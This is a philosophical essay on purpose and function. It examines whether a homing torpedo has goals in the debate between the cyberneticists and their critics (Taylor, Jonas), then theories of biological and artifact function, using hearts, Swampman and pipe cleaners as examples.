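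Over the length of one chase, it makes very little difference, and an engineer could use the same equations to predict the car's path in both cases. But much of the example's force comes from the words "running him down". An ambulance driver trying to bring the man his medicine would follow him in much the same way until the last few yards. We can't tell these purposes apart from the car's behaviour during the chase, and we know which one applies because Rosenblueth and Wiener have told us.

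Longer observation would also distinguish the human driver from a simple mechanism. The driver might give up if he recognised the man as his brother, continue on foot if the fuel ran out, or try again the next day. The mechanism would do none of these things unless its designers had provided for them. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, since these are still differences in behaviour. But they would have to say that a machine with all the driver's responses, in every situation, would also have all his purposes. The car example does not help to decide whether that is true.

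Rosenblueth and Wiener had rebuked Taylor for not giving an account of purpose himself. In a rejoinder, he admitted the omission and supplied one. On his analysis, people act purposefully when they desire some future state of affairs, believe that what they are doing will help to bring it about, and act as they do partly because of that desire and belief. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. Taylor said that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also remarked that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that one must recognise purpose from the act.

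Taylor's analysis counts the torpedo as purposeful only if it has desires and beliefs. This ties goals to intentionality, since a desire is always for something. But the remark about the chair weakens the case for excluding the torpedo. We credit the man with a belief about the chair because he sat down on it without hesitating, and McCarthy would later credit a thermostat with a belief about the room because it turned on the heat. If such behavior is enough for a belief, Taylor needed some further reason to deny beliefs to machines, and if it is not enough, the man may not have had one.

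Taylor also observed that the cybernetic idea was not new. Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher whose seminar Wiener had attended as a student, had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with thermostats and steam-engine governors among the examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had proposed that an action is purposeful when it occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. He doubted that a thermostat met this standard, because although its response fits the change in the room, he saw no grounds for saying that it acts for the sake of that fit. Perry thought talk of means and ends became appropriate only with learning, when an animal tries one thing after another, keeps what succeeds, and has a drive of its own that determines what counts as success. The torpedoes of the 1940s could not learn in this way, and the 1943 definition did not require it.

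### Searching for what isn't there

If a goal consists in a relation to another object, that object has to exist. Taylor gave the example of the knights who searched for the Holy Grail. Their search had a purpose, but there was no Grail for them to stand in any relation to, and no signals from it to guide them. He also mentioned goals that lie in the future, such as the adult form towards which a young organism develops. Perry had already noticed the problem in 1918, when he described someone hunting for a pin where there was none. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised it again in 1959, and it became a standard objection to the cybernetic definition.

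The torpedo has the same problem. If its crew fires it at a shadow on their instruments, it runs through empty water. On the 1943 definition it then has no goal, because there is nothing for it to reach a correlation with. Yet its mechanism is in the same state as that of an identical torpedo one mile behind a ship, too far away for its microphones to detect. It would be odd if the presence of that ship determined whether the torpedo was pursuing anything.

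One way out is to leave out the ship and define the goal as the state that the mechanism tends to restore, as one can with a thermostat. But a torpedo alone in a silent ocean would then count as having reached its goal from the start. The rudder turns whenever the sound is unequal on the two sides, so the state it restores is equal loudness, and in silence the two readings are already equal.

Perry's solution was better. He suggested that a search is related to a missing pin as a lock is related to a key that would fit it but that nobody has made. Similarly, we can describe the torpedo by what it would do if a ship were within range. Sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and a torpedo in an empty sea is likewise disposed to approach a ship. This disposition does not depend on anyone's attitude, so the torpedo would still have it if its crew forgot about it.

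This disposition still does not quite match the knight's search. The torpedo would also approach a decoy that makes the same noise as a ship, just as the knight might go home happy with a skilful forgery of the Grail. The knight would have made a mistake, because he wanted the Grail itself, and he might be bitterly disappointed to learn the truth. It is difficult to say that the torpedo has made a mistake, except in the sense that it failed to do what the navy wanted, because its mechanism responds to noise and it found a noise. Taylor's analysis accounts for the difference, since a desire can be for a particular thing, even one that does not exist. But the problem is then to explain aboutness instead of goals, and anyone who wants to say that the torpedo has a goal as definite as the knight's will have to show that some state of the torpedo is about ships and not just sensitive to noise.

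Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that Taylor and Scheffler mostly attacked the 1943 paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides more or less took the concept of feedback for granted. Much of the trouble does seem to come from the paper's behaviourism, which rules out looking inside the machine. A torpedo with a jammed rudder might hit a ship that happened to cross its path, and a record of that one run could look exactly like a successful pursuit. Someone who opened the casing would see the difference. The claim that a torpedo has a goal is therefore easier to defend without that rule.

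### Jonas and the missing pilot

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger and later emigrated to North America, published his critique of cybernetics in 1953. He objected to the claim that the same concepts apply in exactly the same sense to guided weapons and to animals, though not to feedback as an engineering principle. He went further than Taylor by also trying to say what the weapons lack.

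He began with the idea that a goal is a final condition. Every process that ends has a final condition, so death would be the goal of every life. Maximum entropy, the state in which energy has spread out so evenly that nothing further can happen, would be the goal of the universe.

This objection is sound against the bare definition of purposeful behaviour, but requiring feedback rules out the examples. An animal's control systems act to prevent its death for as long as they work, for instance by making it breathe faster when it runs short of oxygen. They do not detect how far it is from being dead and act to close the gap. Likewise, nothing in a cooling gas responds to the difference between its present state and maximum entropy.

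A pendulum is a more difficult case for the feedback theory. The further one pulls it from its resting point, the harder gravity pulls it back, so the gap does seem to drive a change that reduces the gap. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a pendulum returning to rest with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, and takes it as obvious that only the woodpecker has a goal. He thinks the difference has to do with value, because grubs are good for the woodpecker but coming to rest does nothing for the pendulum. The 1943 paper allows a less ambitious answer, that a pendulum is passive because it gets its energy from whoever pushed it. Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer use this answer once they accepted the compass needle as purposeful in 1950, since a compass needle returns to north in much the same way as a pendulum returns to rest.

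Jonas also accused the 1943 paper of mixing two points of view in its treatment of the clock. A clock has a final condition, since it eventually runs down and stops. We can disregard this only because stopping is not what a clock is for, which depends on what its makers intended. But if their intentions count, the clock has a purpose after all, which is to tell the time.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could avoid this problem by giving a different reason for excluding the clock. An ordinary clock cannot detect that it is slow, so it does not correct itself. A radio-controlled clock compares its reading with a broadcast signal and moves its hands to match. On a feedback theory, only the radio-controlled clock has a goal, though people use both to tell the time. The distinction no longer relies on the makers' intentions or on the notion of a final condition, which never suited machines like the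 thermostat, whose work is never finished.

Jonas's argument about the torpedo, as Sachs (2022) reconstructs it in *Naturalized Teleology*, starts with a human pilot steering one towards a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is only an instrument. Jonas then replaces the pilot with a regulator that links the sensors to the rudder. The regulator has no purpose, because it is another mechanical part and, like the others, cannot resist decay. He also thinks it makes no sense to suppose that the purpose has suddenly passed to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo is still an instrument, but it now serves the purpose of the person who launched it.

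Jonas argues that the whole torpedo has no purpose because it is an instrument, not merely because no part of it has one. Inferring this from the parts alone would be a fallacy of composition, since no single cell in the pilot's brain wants to sink a ship, yet the pilot does. But being an instrument doesn't settle the matter, because a herding dog is the shepherd's instrument and still has purposes of its own.

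Replacing the pilot with a regulator is more instructive. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made the same substitution for the driver of the car and concluded that nothing important changes. The two sides could draw opposite lessons because a pilot both steers the torpedo and has some reason for doing so, such as hatred of the enemy, loyalty to the crew or fear of the captain. The regulator takes over only the steering. If news of a ceasefire came over the radio, the pilot would have a reason to turn away, but the regulator would carry on to the ship. So the steering mechanism may well still pursue the goal of reaching the ship, but nothing on board has a reason to pursue it.

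Jonas expressed this as a contrast between serving a purpose and having one. A torpedo serves the purposes of a navy, just as a hammer serves those of a carpenter. Nahas similarly argues that the purposes of artifacts presuppose an agent for whom the artifact does its job, so comparing animals with artifacts cannot explain what it is to be an agent. Borrowed purposes have to come from somewhere, so some purposes are not borrowed, but it does not follow that every purpose of an artifact is borrowed. A torpedo that turns on its own submarine, for example, serves nobody's purpose but is still steering towards something.

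Jonas also objected that the cyberneticists explained behaviour, purpose and thought in terms of feedback but made an exception of their own. A scientist who proposes a theory is trying to find out the truth and judges the theory by how well it does so, not just as the latest output of a self-correcting mechanism. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues had indeed traced the concept of purpose to our awareness of our own voluntary activity, which an outside observer cannot detect from a record of inputs and outputs.

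That is a fair criticism of the method, and it supports Taylor's remark about how we know our own purposes. But the scientists could admit that people know their own purposes from the inside and still claim that those purposes consist in complicated feedback. Similarly, a diver knows without looking which way her arm is bent, even though its position is an ordinary physical fact. So the objection leaves open whether a torpedo has a goal.

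### Why need?

Jonas held that a living thing has purposes because it has needs. An animal must keep taking in food and oxygen to survive, so it depends on its surroundings even as it maintains itself as something separate from them, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". Its concern for its own survival connects its perception to its movement, and it moves towards food because the food matters to it. A torpedo has sensors and a rudder, but it has nothing at stake. In Jonas's view, only living things have needs, and so only they have purposes of their own.

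Whether this is a reason to deny the torpedo a goal depends on how closely needs and goals are connected. People often have one without the other. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C for centuries before anyone knew that it existed, so they cannot have been pursuing it as such. People also pursue goals that serve no need, such as completing a stamp collection, and some that conflict with their needs. A hunger striker refuses food, and a pilot who deliberately crashes into a ship dies in reaching the goal. If every goal had to serve a need of the one pursuing it, the hunger striker and the pilot would not have the goals they plainly have.

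Jonas could retreat to a more modest claim, that only a being with needs can have goals, whether or not a particular goal serves those needs. The hunger striker would qualify, since refusing food is a protest only for someone who needs it. This claim is more plausible but needs an argument, and Jonas based his on experience. He thought we recognise need in other living things because we are alive ourselves and have felt it from the inside. He imagined an all-knowing mathematician with a complete physical description of the world, and claimed that this being would find only particles passing through certain regions and never notice that some of them made up an organism. Searle's example of a God who sees no screwdrivers is similar.

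If Jonas is right about the mathematician, nobody could establish from the outside that a thing had needs, so those who attribute a purpose to the torpedo could ask how he knows that it has no needs. We know from our own lives that living things have needs, but it does not obviously follow that nothing else has them, still less that a thing must have needs to have a goal.

In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk defends the control account, on which purposiveness is negative feedback, against an argument of Taylor's, and leaves it to evolution to explain how feedback systems came to exist in nature. Control accounts for what we most expect of a thing with a goal, that it will keep adjusting what it does until it gets there, but not for why getting there should matter. Need accounts for why it matters, but does not determine what a creature is pursuing at a given moment, since a hungry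 cat may be stalking a mouse or a bird, or waiting by its bowl. Need therefore seems to be the better account of what is good for a thing, and control the better account of what it is pursuing. Both sides called their subject "purpose", which made the disagreement look more complete than it was.

Sachs accepts Jonas's verdict on the torpedo but thinks that science can explain need after all. He relies on the organisational approach in theoretical biology, according to which an organism's parts constrain the flow of matter and energy through it so that they keep one another, and hence the organism, in existence. Both the organism and the torpedo involve circular causation, but an organism's activity also maintains the parts that carry it out. The torpedo's steering affects the sound that reaches it, and the sound affects the steering, while the casing, motor and microphones stay as the factory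 made them.

If Sachs is right, need is a physical condition that does not depend on our sympathy, so a manufactured thing could in principle have needs. Some machines made of living cells are now candidates. The torpedo is a very poor one, because it does not repair itself or renew its fuel, and it destroys itself if it reaches its target.

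## The heart: do biological functions also depend on observers?

Jonas compared whole torpedoes with whole animals, but people often draw the same contrast between their parts. A torpedo's rudder is for steering because engineers fitted it to steer. A heart seems to be for pumping blood whatever anyone thinks, and hearts pumped blood long before William Harvey published his account of the circulation in 1628.

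Searle holds that even the heart's function is observer-relative. If he is right, a machine whose function depends on us is no different from an organ in that respect. Otherwise, something about the heart makes its function intrinsic, and a machine might have that too.

### What "function" adds to "pumps"

Searle accepts as intrinsic facts that the heart pumps blood and that this helps to keep the animal alive. But he thinks that calling pumping the heart's function also places those facts in a system of values in which survival and reproduction are good. As evidence, he notes that once we talk of functions, we also speak of heart disease, malfunction, and better and worse hearts, whereas we don't speak of better and worse stones unless somebody has a use for them.

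To show that a heart's or a tumour's function depends on our values, he imagines changing the values while hearts and tumours stay as they are. If people believed that their highest duty was to praise God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisy heart would be better than a quiet one. If we valued death and extinction above all, a function of cancer would be to speed death.

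He accepts that biologists discover functions. Given that we already value survival, we could discover that hearts serve it by pumping, but on his view the only facts discovered were causal. He also calls the heart's function "nonagentive", in contrast to the "agentive" functions of things that people use. A bathtub keeps its function only while people go on using it as a bathtub, but a heart goes on working as a heart even when nobody is paying attention.

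So the heart's function depends on us much more loosely than a screwdriver's does. The argument requires only that somebody values survival, and in one place Searle seems to require even less. He says that money would have the hidden function of maintaining the power relations in a society if its unintended effects served some end, "even if it is not a teleology shared by the speaker". A sociologist who detested those power relations could discover the function. But if the end need not be the speaker's, it is unclear why it has to be anybody's. Pumping contributes to survival whether or not anyone wants anything to survive, just as the moon has a speed relative to the sun whether or not anyone is interested in the sun. A mind seems necessary only to choose survival, rather than noise, as the end that counts.

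Searle also argues that functions, like beliefs, involve a mind, because swapping two descriptions of the same thing can make a true statement about either one false. Oars are for rowing, and rowing is just pressing on the water with something that pivots at a fixed point, yet he denies that oars are for pressing on the water in this way. Similarly, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is. He says that such a swap cannot make a true statement about causes false.

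This is weak evidence, because some explanations that have nothing to do with minds also resist the swap. A black wall grows hot in the sun because it is black. Even if black is the mayor's favourite colour, it would be wrong to say that the wall grows hot because it is the mayor's favourite colour. If a statement of function partly explains why something is there, we should expect it to resist the swap for the same reason.

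### There because of what it does

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that functions are explanations of just this sort, in an article that, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively changed the direction of the debate. On Wright's definition, "the function of X is Z" means that

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart both pumps and thumps, and both effects meet the second condition. Only pumping meets the first, since animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they make a noise. Searle concedes that if this analysis were correct, functions would not be observer-relative, because the reason a thing is there does not depend on what we value.

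The definition does not require an effect to bring about its own cause, although it can sound that way because a heart must exist before it can pump. Natural selection depends on the effects a trait had in earlier generations. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) uses the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think have the function of deterring biting flies. Suppose that one zebra in a hundred once had stripes, that foals took after their parents, and that flies troubled the plain zebras so much that striped ones left 10 per cent more offspring. The ratio of striped to plain zebras would start at 1 to 99 and grow by a tenth in each generation. After 100 generations it would be about 139 to 1, so more than 99 zebras in 100 would have stripes. Without the flies, it would have stayed at 1 to 99. Zebras would therefore have stripes now because stripes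 deterred flies in earlier generations. Stripes also entertain people on safari, but this had no part in making them common.

Ruth Millikan gave the idea a more exact form in 1984 and defended it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). In her account, a thing can acquire a "proper function" in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist because they did. Or it may come from a device that has the function itself and normally performs it by producing things of that sort, in which case the product's function is derived. For example, a cuttlefish's skin has the function of hiding the animal. On a seabed unlike any its ancestors met, the skin may form a pattern that no cuttlefish has worn before. The pattern is not a copy of an earlier one, but it still has the derived function of hiding the cuttlefish there.

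This definition does not mention cells or genes, and Millikan applies it to customs, words, learned behaviour and artifacts as well as organs. She also applies it to conscious intentions, arguing that their proper functions coincide with what the person intends. This reverses Searle's order of explanation, in which minds assign functions to everything else, because Millikan uses functions to help explain how a mind can intend anything.

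Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), made the narrower claim that the proper function of a biological trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it, which is the usual form of the selected-effects theory. Buller distinguishes two versions of the historical theory that philosophers had conflated. The weaker version requires only that a trait helped its bearer's ancestors to survive and reproduce, and that they passed it on, not that selection favored it over alternatives. If every zebra had always had stripes, selection would have had no stripeless zebras to remove, but stripes could still have a function under the weaker version.

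### A heart that cannot pump

A heart that has stopped is like Searle's badly made safety valve, which is for preventing explosions although it prevents none. The heart is still for pumping, or there would be nothing wrong with it. Millikan thinks that theories based on what a thing can do now break down here, because they have to explain how the useless item belongs with the useful ones. Resemblance is not enough, because a piece of driftwood may be just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle may look like no other can opener, fail to open cans, and still be one. Nor is it enough that most things of the kind succeed, since a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate.

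She recalls the brake that Christopher Robin made for his train, which he called a very good brake that hadn't worked yet. The joke is that he calls it very good, but nobody objects to his calling it a brake.

Millikan argues that nobody can specify normal conditions without arguing in a circle or looking at the past. She is answering the view that a thing is for whatever it would do under normal conditions, and that a stopped heart is in abnormal ones. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not underwater or just after swallowing cyanide. If "normal" means the conditions in which the mouse works properly, the explanation is circular. If it means the average conditions for mice, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would make outer space normal for the one left behind, and its main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. She suggests that the relevant conditions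 are those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them to survive.

A historical account of function explains failure simply. A heart has the function of pumping because of its past, so it keeps that function even if its present state leaves it unable to pump. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, properties that a thing has because of how it came about.

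Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that even this account leaves no room for malfunction. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, so if membership in the functional kind requires that capacity, a heart that cannot pump is not a member and has no function to fail at. Sullivan-Bissett agrees that historical theories need adjustment and proposes two conditions for membership in a functional kind that a defective trait can still meet. One natural repair is to define membership by descent. A diseased heart grew from inherited genes by the same route as the hearts that pumped, so on this view it belongs to the kind even if it cannot pump.

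### Colds, synapses and rocks on a beach

Searle objects that the historical theories assign functions to the wrong things. Colds spread cold germs, and if they did not, there would be no colds. So on Wright's account, and apparently on Millikan's, the function of colds is to spread germs. But on the ordinary view, colds have no function, or if they have one, it is certainly not that.

The example confuses a trait of the virus with a trait of the patient. If some strains of virus became common because they made people sneeze, then causing sneezes has the function of spreading the virus, and a biologist could investigate whether this is so. The patient's ability to sneeze is a different trait with a different history, presumably one of clearing the nose. Searle's sentence sounds absurd partly because we are on the patient's side. He could reply that this shows how much our values govern what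 we call a function. But a biologist who says that causing sneezes has the function of spreading the virus does not want it to spread, and it is hard to trace a function to our values when nobody welcomes it.

Garson would extend functions further still. Millikan's definition of a direct proper function requires copying, but Garson thinks it is enough for a thing to have outlasted its rivals because of something it did. His main example is the synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. Synapses do not reproduce, but in a growing brain some survive at the expense of others.

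Experiments on kittens in the 1960s showed this process. Most cells in the relevant layer of a kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. When the experimenters covered one eye from birth, most of those cells came to respond only to the open eye over the next few months, and they did not change back when the patch was removed. Kittens with both eyes covered kept their two-eyed cells, so the experimenters inferred that active synapses had displaced the idle ones, rather than the idle ones simply withering from disuse. On Garson's view, the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because they survived by doing so.

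Garson defends the extension by appealing to the reasons for accepting the selected-effects theory. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for traits that fail to perform their functions. He argues that a history of being kept does all of this as well as a history of being copied, so requiring copying is arbitrary. Millikan could reach nearly the same verdict without giving up the copying requirement, since the brain's capacity to select among synapses presumably evolved, and the surviving synapses would then have derived functions. Garson finds this needlessly roundabout. His version also covers learning by trial and error, as when a baby finds that a more piercing cry brings its father and cries that way from then on.

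Rocks on a beach seem to show that the idea is absurd. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness has a purpose. Garson replies that selection takes place only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances, and that each rock on a beach lasts as long as it would have without the others. Neander raised a harder case, a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves move them. Garson answers that in a true population each member interacts with many others, not only with its neighbours, a condition he takes from the philosopher John Matthewson.

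But a stone-polisher's tumbling drum seems to meet that condition. Every stone sooner or later strikes every other, and the hard ones outlast the soft ones partly by wearing them away. It is no easier to believe that hardness has gained a purpose in the drum than on the beach. Copying alone does not solve the problem either. One critic of the older theory imagined a machine that makes more copies of a ball bearing the smoother it is, but smoothness does not seem to become the bearing's purpose. Garson admitted in 2024 that his formulation of the theory created new problems, and he still relies on populations to solve them.

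Tim Lewens, another philosopher of biology, concluded that looking for a principled line between genuine and merely apparent functions is a waste of time. But there may be a better explanation of why the drum and the brain seem so different. A synapse that carries visual information benefits the kitten, which needs to see, while a stone that survives the drum benefits nothing. If this is the difference that matters, a function requires some kind of benefit as well as a history of selection. Without that requirement, many machines could acquire functions very easily, since people and mechanical processes are always sorting things and keeping some of them.

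Dussault and Bouchard (2025) apply Garson's theory to ecology in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* and find that it avoids some of the difficulties the older theory has there.

### A standard or only a history?

Searle's most general argument is modelled on one that G. E. Moore made about goodness in 1903. Moore observed that if someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good, and he concluded that no definition of that sort could be right. When someone defines functions in natural terms, Searle similarly asks what is so functional about functions defined that way. He argues that if the definition mentions only causes, functions are "just causes like any others". If it treats life, health or reproduction as worth having, it brings in our values, and functions are observer-relative.

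If applied generally, the argument would rule out identities that are true. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, or what is so watery about hydrogen and oxygen, yet water is H2O. Millikan offers her account as a definition of the same kind as "water is H2O". It identifies what people were talking about without analysing what they had in mind. Harvey could know that the heart was for pumping without knowing what being for something consists in. Neander shared the theory but not this defence of it, and argued in her 1991 paper that conceptual analysis still has an important role in the philosophy of science.

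Searle can reply that functions, unlike water, involve a standard, and that no list of causes contains a standard. He grants that Millikan can describe things that fail to perform their functions, but he thinks she leaves out what makes one heart better than another. His dilemma therefore adds little to this complaint about standards, which is the part that needs an answer.

Selection provides a standard that sorts hearts into those that meet it and those that don't. A heart meets the standard if it does what earlier hearts did that led to there being hearts now, and whether it does so doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. This is all Garson means when he calls functions normative. But selection doesn't give anybody a reason to care whether a trait meets the standard. Garson suggests, for example, that male jealousy may have the function of making men wary of unfaithful partners. If so, a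 man who never feels jealous has a trait that isn't performing its function, but the history of the species gives nobody a reason to treat him for it.

Both sides can seem right because the two kinds of standard differ. Searle is right that when we call a diseased heart bad, we usually mean more than that it differs from its ancestors in a certain respect. Because we care about the patient, we also mean that the disease is bad. But the jealous man and the cold virus show that biologists can identify a function without thinking that anyone should be glad when it succeeds. So there is a mind-independent standard for functions in the modest sense, though perhaps not in Searle's richer sense.

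The modest standard is somewhat vague. Penguins descend from birds that flew, yet a penguin that cannot fly has nothing wrong with it. Selected-effects theorists therefore base functions on recent selection, and no fact settles exactly how recent it has to be. But this vagueness does not make functions depend on observers, just as the vagueness of "tall" does not make a person's height depend on them.

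Searle's example of people who worship thumping noises also helps to separate valuing an effect from selecting for it. Suppose that the worshippers kept goats and for a thousand generations bred only from the animals with the loudest hearts. Loud hearts would become common because they were loud, and on the selected-effects theory thumping would be among their functions. If the sect then died out and the goats ran wild, their hearts would still be loud because breeders had once favoured loud ones. The function would have come from the worshippers' values, but it would not consist in those values. If the worshippers had only admired the noise and never bred for it, the hearts would have no such history of selection. Garson accepts that minds can take part in selection in this way, but he denies that the resulting function depends on anyone's present goals or interests.

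### A heart with no past

If functions depend on history, two physically identical hearts can differ in function. Searle rejects this. He believes the Darwinian account of how hearts came about, but says his heart would still function to pump blood even if no such account were true.

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure coincidence, leaving behind an exact duplicate of a man. Philosophers call the duplicate Swampman. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) supposes that the man has a heart attack when a clot lodges in one of his coronary arteries, and that his duplicate appears at that moment with the same clot in the same place. Both men clutch their chests, but on the selected-effects theory only the original man's heart is failing, because the duplicate's heart isn't supposed to do anything. We compare it with a human heart because it looks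 like one, but it has no connection with human hearts.

Millikan accepts this result. She says the duplicate's heart "really would not have a purpose", although it would show enough signs of purpose to fool even a sophisticated observer, much as fool's gold has taken in many people who knew what "gold" meant. She adds that nothing nearly so complex has ever come into existence without the right sort of history. In our world, a complex, well-organised structure is a reliable sign of a function, but it is not what gives a thing its function, just as turning litmus paper red is not what makes something an acid.

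Her reply shows that the case does not refute a theory about what functions in fact are, but it leaves the suspicion that history is the wrong thing to care about. Christopher Boorse had already suggested that biologists would not withdraw their claims about the functions of lions' organs if they learned that lions sprang into existence in one enormous accident. It is hard to imagine that they would, since they would go on using the same textbooks and curing the same diseases.

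The duplicate's surgeon would also clear the artery without first asking about his ancestors. She would do it because he would otherwise die, a reason that concerns what is good for him rather than what earlier hearts did. Some of the force of the example therefore comes from his evident need for a working heart. A defender of selected effects can accept that he has this need while denying that his heart has the function. A critic will say that once the need is admitted, there is no reason to withhold the word "function".

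Lalor looks for a middle position on whether the duplicate can think about anything. Suppose a fly is buzzing around the duplicate and he waves it away, following it with his eyes. At first his inner states have no connection with flies. But as soon as he begins to track the fly, signals from his surroundings reinforce the states that are guiding his hand, and those states persist partly because of what they are doing. Lalor thinks this is enough history for the states to be about the fly. On his view, the duplicate acquires real thoughts one by one as he deals with the world, without needing ancestors or a long education.

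The same reasoning extends to the heart, which pumps blood to its own muscle. Within a few minutes, the duplicate's heart would still be alive partly because it had been pumping. Garson could not count this as selection, because the heart has not outlasted any rivals. The organisational approach that Sachs used to explain need requires only parts that keep one another going, so it would give the heart a function almost at once.

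### The heart as part of a mechanism

The historical theorists and their critics mostly assume that the function of the heart should explain why there are hearts. Robert Cummins (1975) rejects this assumption in *Functional Analysis*, arguing that scientists refer to functions to explain what a larger system can do. His model is an assembly line. We explain how the line can produce a car by dividing the work into simpler tasks, and the function of each worker or machine is the task that appears in the explanation. Anything else a worker does, such as whistling, is not part of his function.

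On this causal-role theory, a part has a function relative to an analysis of something the system can do. The part has the function of doing F if it can do F in the system and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appealing to that ability. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulation transports food, oxygen and wastes. Biologists nearly always have this analysis in mind, so they leave it unstated.

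Cummins thinks such explanations reveal why a thing is there only when it is an artifact, because they then show what the person who put it there had in mind. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, where it happens to cast a shadow like the pointer of a sundial. The local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is now to tell the time, but that is not why it is there.

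Cummins extends the point to organs. Freshwater protozoans, which are single-celled, have a small chamber called a contractile vacuole that expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although they are at risk of having too little water. Cummins concludes that the processes that give each organism its vacuole do not depend on what the vacuole does. He writes that natural selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set" by removing organisms with worse plans. The zebra example partly supports him, since no zebra ever grew a stripe because stripes deter flies. But people who ask why zebras have stripes usually want to know why nearly all of them do, and part of the answer is that stripes deter flies.

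His theory makes functions relative to what someone chooses to explain, not to what anyone values. A cancer researcher may explain how a tumour grows by saying that the new blood vessels inside it have the function of feeding it, even though she wants the tumour to die and is not imagining somebody who wants it to live. If she had chosen to explain why the patient was losing weight, she might have mentioned other functions, or none. Once she has fixed the system and the capacity she wants to explain, what the blood vessels contribute is a causal fact that she can get wrong.

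Cummins considers whether his account makes noise-making a function of the heart, since one can analyse the circulation's capacity to make noise. He says such an analysis is worth little when the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole and their organisation explains next to nothing. The noise of the circulation is only the sum of the noises of its parts, whereas transporting oxygen takes a pump, valves and vessels in the right arrangement. How appropriate it is to talk of functions is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on the complexity of the system and not on what anyone admires. He also allows that if the sound of the heartbeat had some psychological effect, it would be natural to call the heart a noise-maker when explaining that effect.

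The theory's weakness is that it explains little about failure. For Cummins, a part whose function is to pump must be capable of pumping, so a heart that has stopped for good no longer has that function. Millikan thinks Cummins has described what it is for a thing to function as something, not what it is for a thing to have a purpose. Clouds function as producers of rain in the water cycle, but producing rain is not their purpose, and a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned. Many philosophers accept both notions and think that biologists switch between them. Neander objected that even physiologists do not use Cummins's notion as he first defined it. In *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017), she argued that they explain how bodies work partly by describing how the parts function when they function properly.

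On the causal-role theory, the heart has a function in the same sense as a machine part does. The metal strip in a thermostat bends and closes a contact, which helps to explain how the device holds a room at 20°C. An engineer who found the thermostat in an abandoned house, without knowing who made it, could work out the strip's function the way Harvey worked out the heart's. On the selected-effects theory, the heart also has a standard of success that it inherits from its past. The strip has a similar past, in which people kept some designs and dropped others. But its makers meant it to work a switch from the beginning, and Artiga observes in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that most philosophers think the first example of a new artifact can already have a function, without inheriting it from earlier examples.

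## The pipe cleaner: what gives an artifact its function?

A pipe cleaner is a length of twisted wire that holds short tufts of fibre. Smokers push one down the stem of a tobacco pipe to soak up moisture and tar. Craft shops now sell pipe cleaners in bright colours, sometimes as "chenille stems". Children bend them into spiders and spectacles, and many of the people who buy them have never used a pipe.

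Pipe cleaners used to be for pipes and are now mostly for crafts, but it is harder to say when the change happened and what caused it. Suppose, to simplify the history, that a father who smokes bends a white cotton pipe cleaner into a dog for his daughter and shows a neighbour how to do it. Teachers take up the idea, and a magazine prints instructions. A factory that has always supplied tobacconists then makes an extra batch of the same white design for schools. The batch sells so well that the factory keeps supplying schools, and it later adds a thick purple kind that would leave fluff in any pipe.

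Philosophers would put the change at different points in this story because they disagree about what gives an artifact its function. Some say it comes from the maker's intention, others from a plan for using the object, and others from the history of copying that led to it. Each view must account for four difficult cases: a prototype, a defective specimen, a new use that becomes standard, and an object such as an amulet, which could never do what it is for.

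### What the maker had in mind

Karen Neander, who traced the functions of organs to natural selection, thought that artifacts acquire theirs much faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she held that a designer need only choose the object believing, or even just hoping, that it will do what the designer wants. Natural selection has no foresight, so it needs a long record of past effects, but a designer can choose an object for an effect it has never had. Users can do the same, so a woman who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. On this view, the father gives the pipe cleaner a new function as soon as he makes the dog.

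Amie Thomasson gives more authority to makers. On her account, a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if its maker intended to make something of that kind and largely succeeded. The maker must have a substantive idea of what such things are, and it must largely match the idea earlier makers had. The inventor of a new kind has no earlier makers to agree with, so the inventor decides what counts as success. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, compares the inventor's position on this account with that of parents naming a child, who cannot be wrong about what the name is.

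The maker's intentions easily explain the functions of prototypes and amulets. If an inventor's first can opener fails to open a can, it is still for opening cans, because that is what she made it to do. An amulet is for warding off evil spirits because its maker hoped it would, even though there are no evil spirits. A defective specimen also keeps its function, although Thomasson's requirement of success limits how defective it can be. A pipe cleaner with a bald patch is still a pipe cleaner, but if the machine runs out of cotton and produces bare wire, the wire is arguably not a pipe cleaner.

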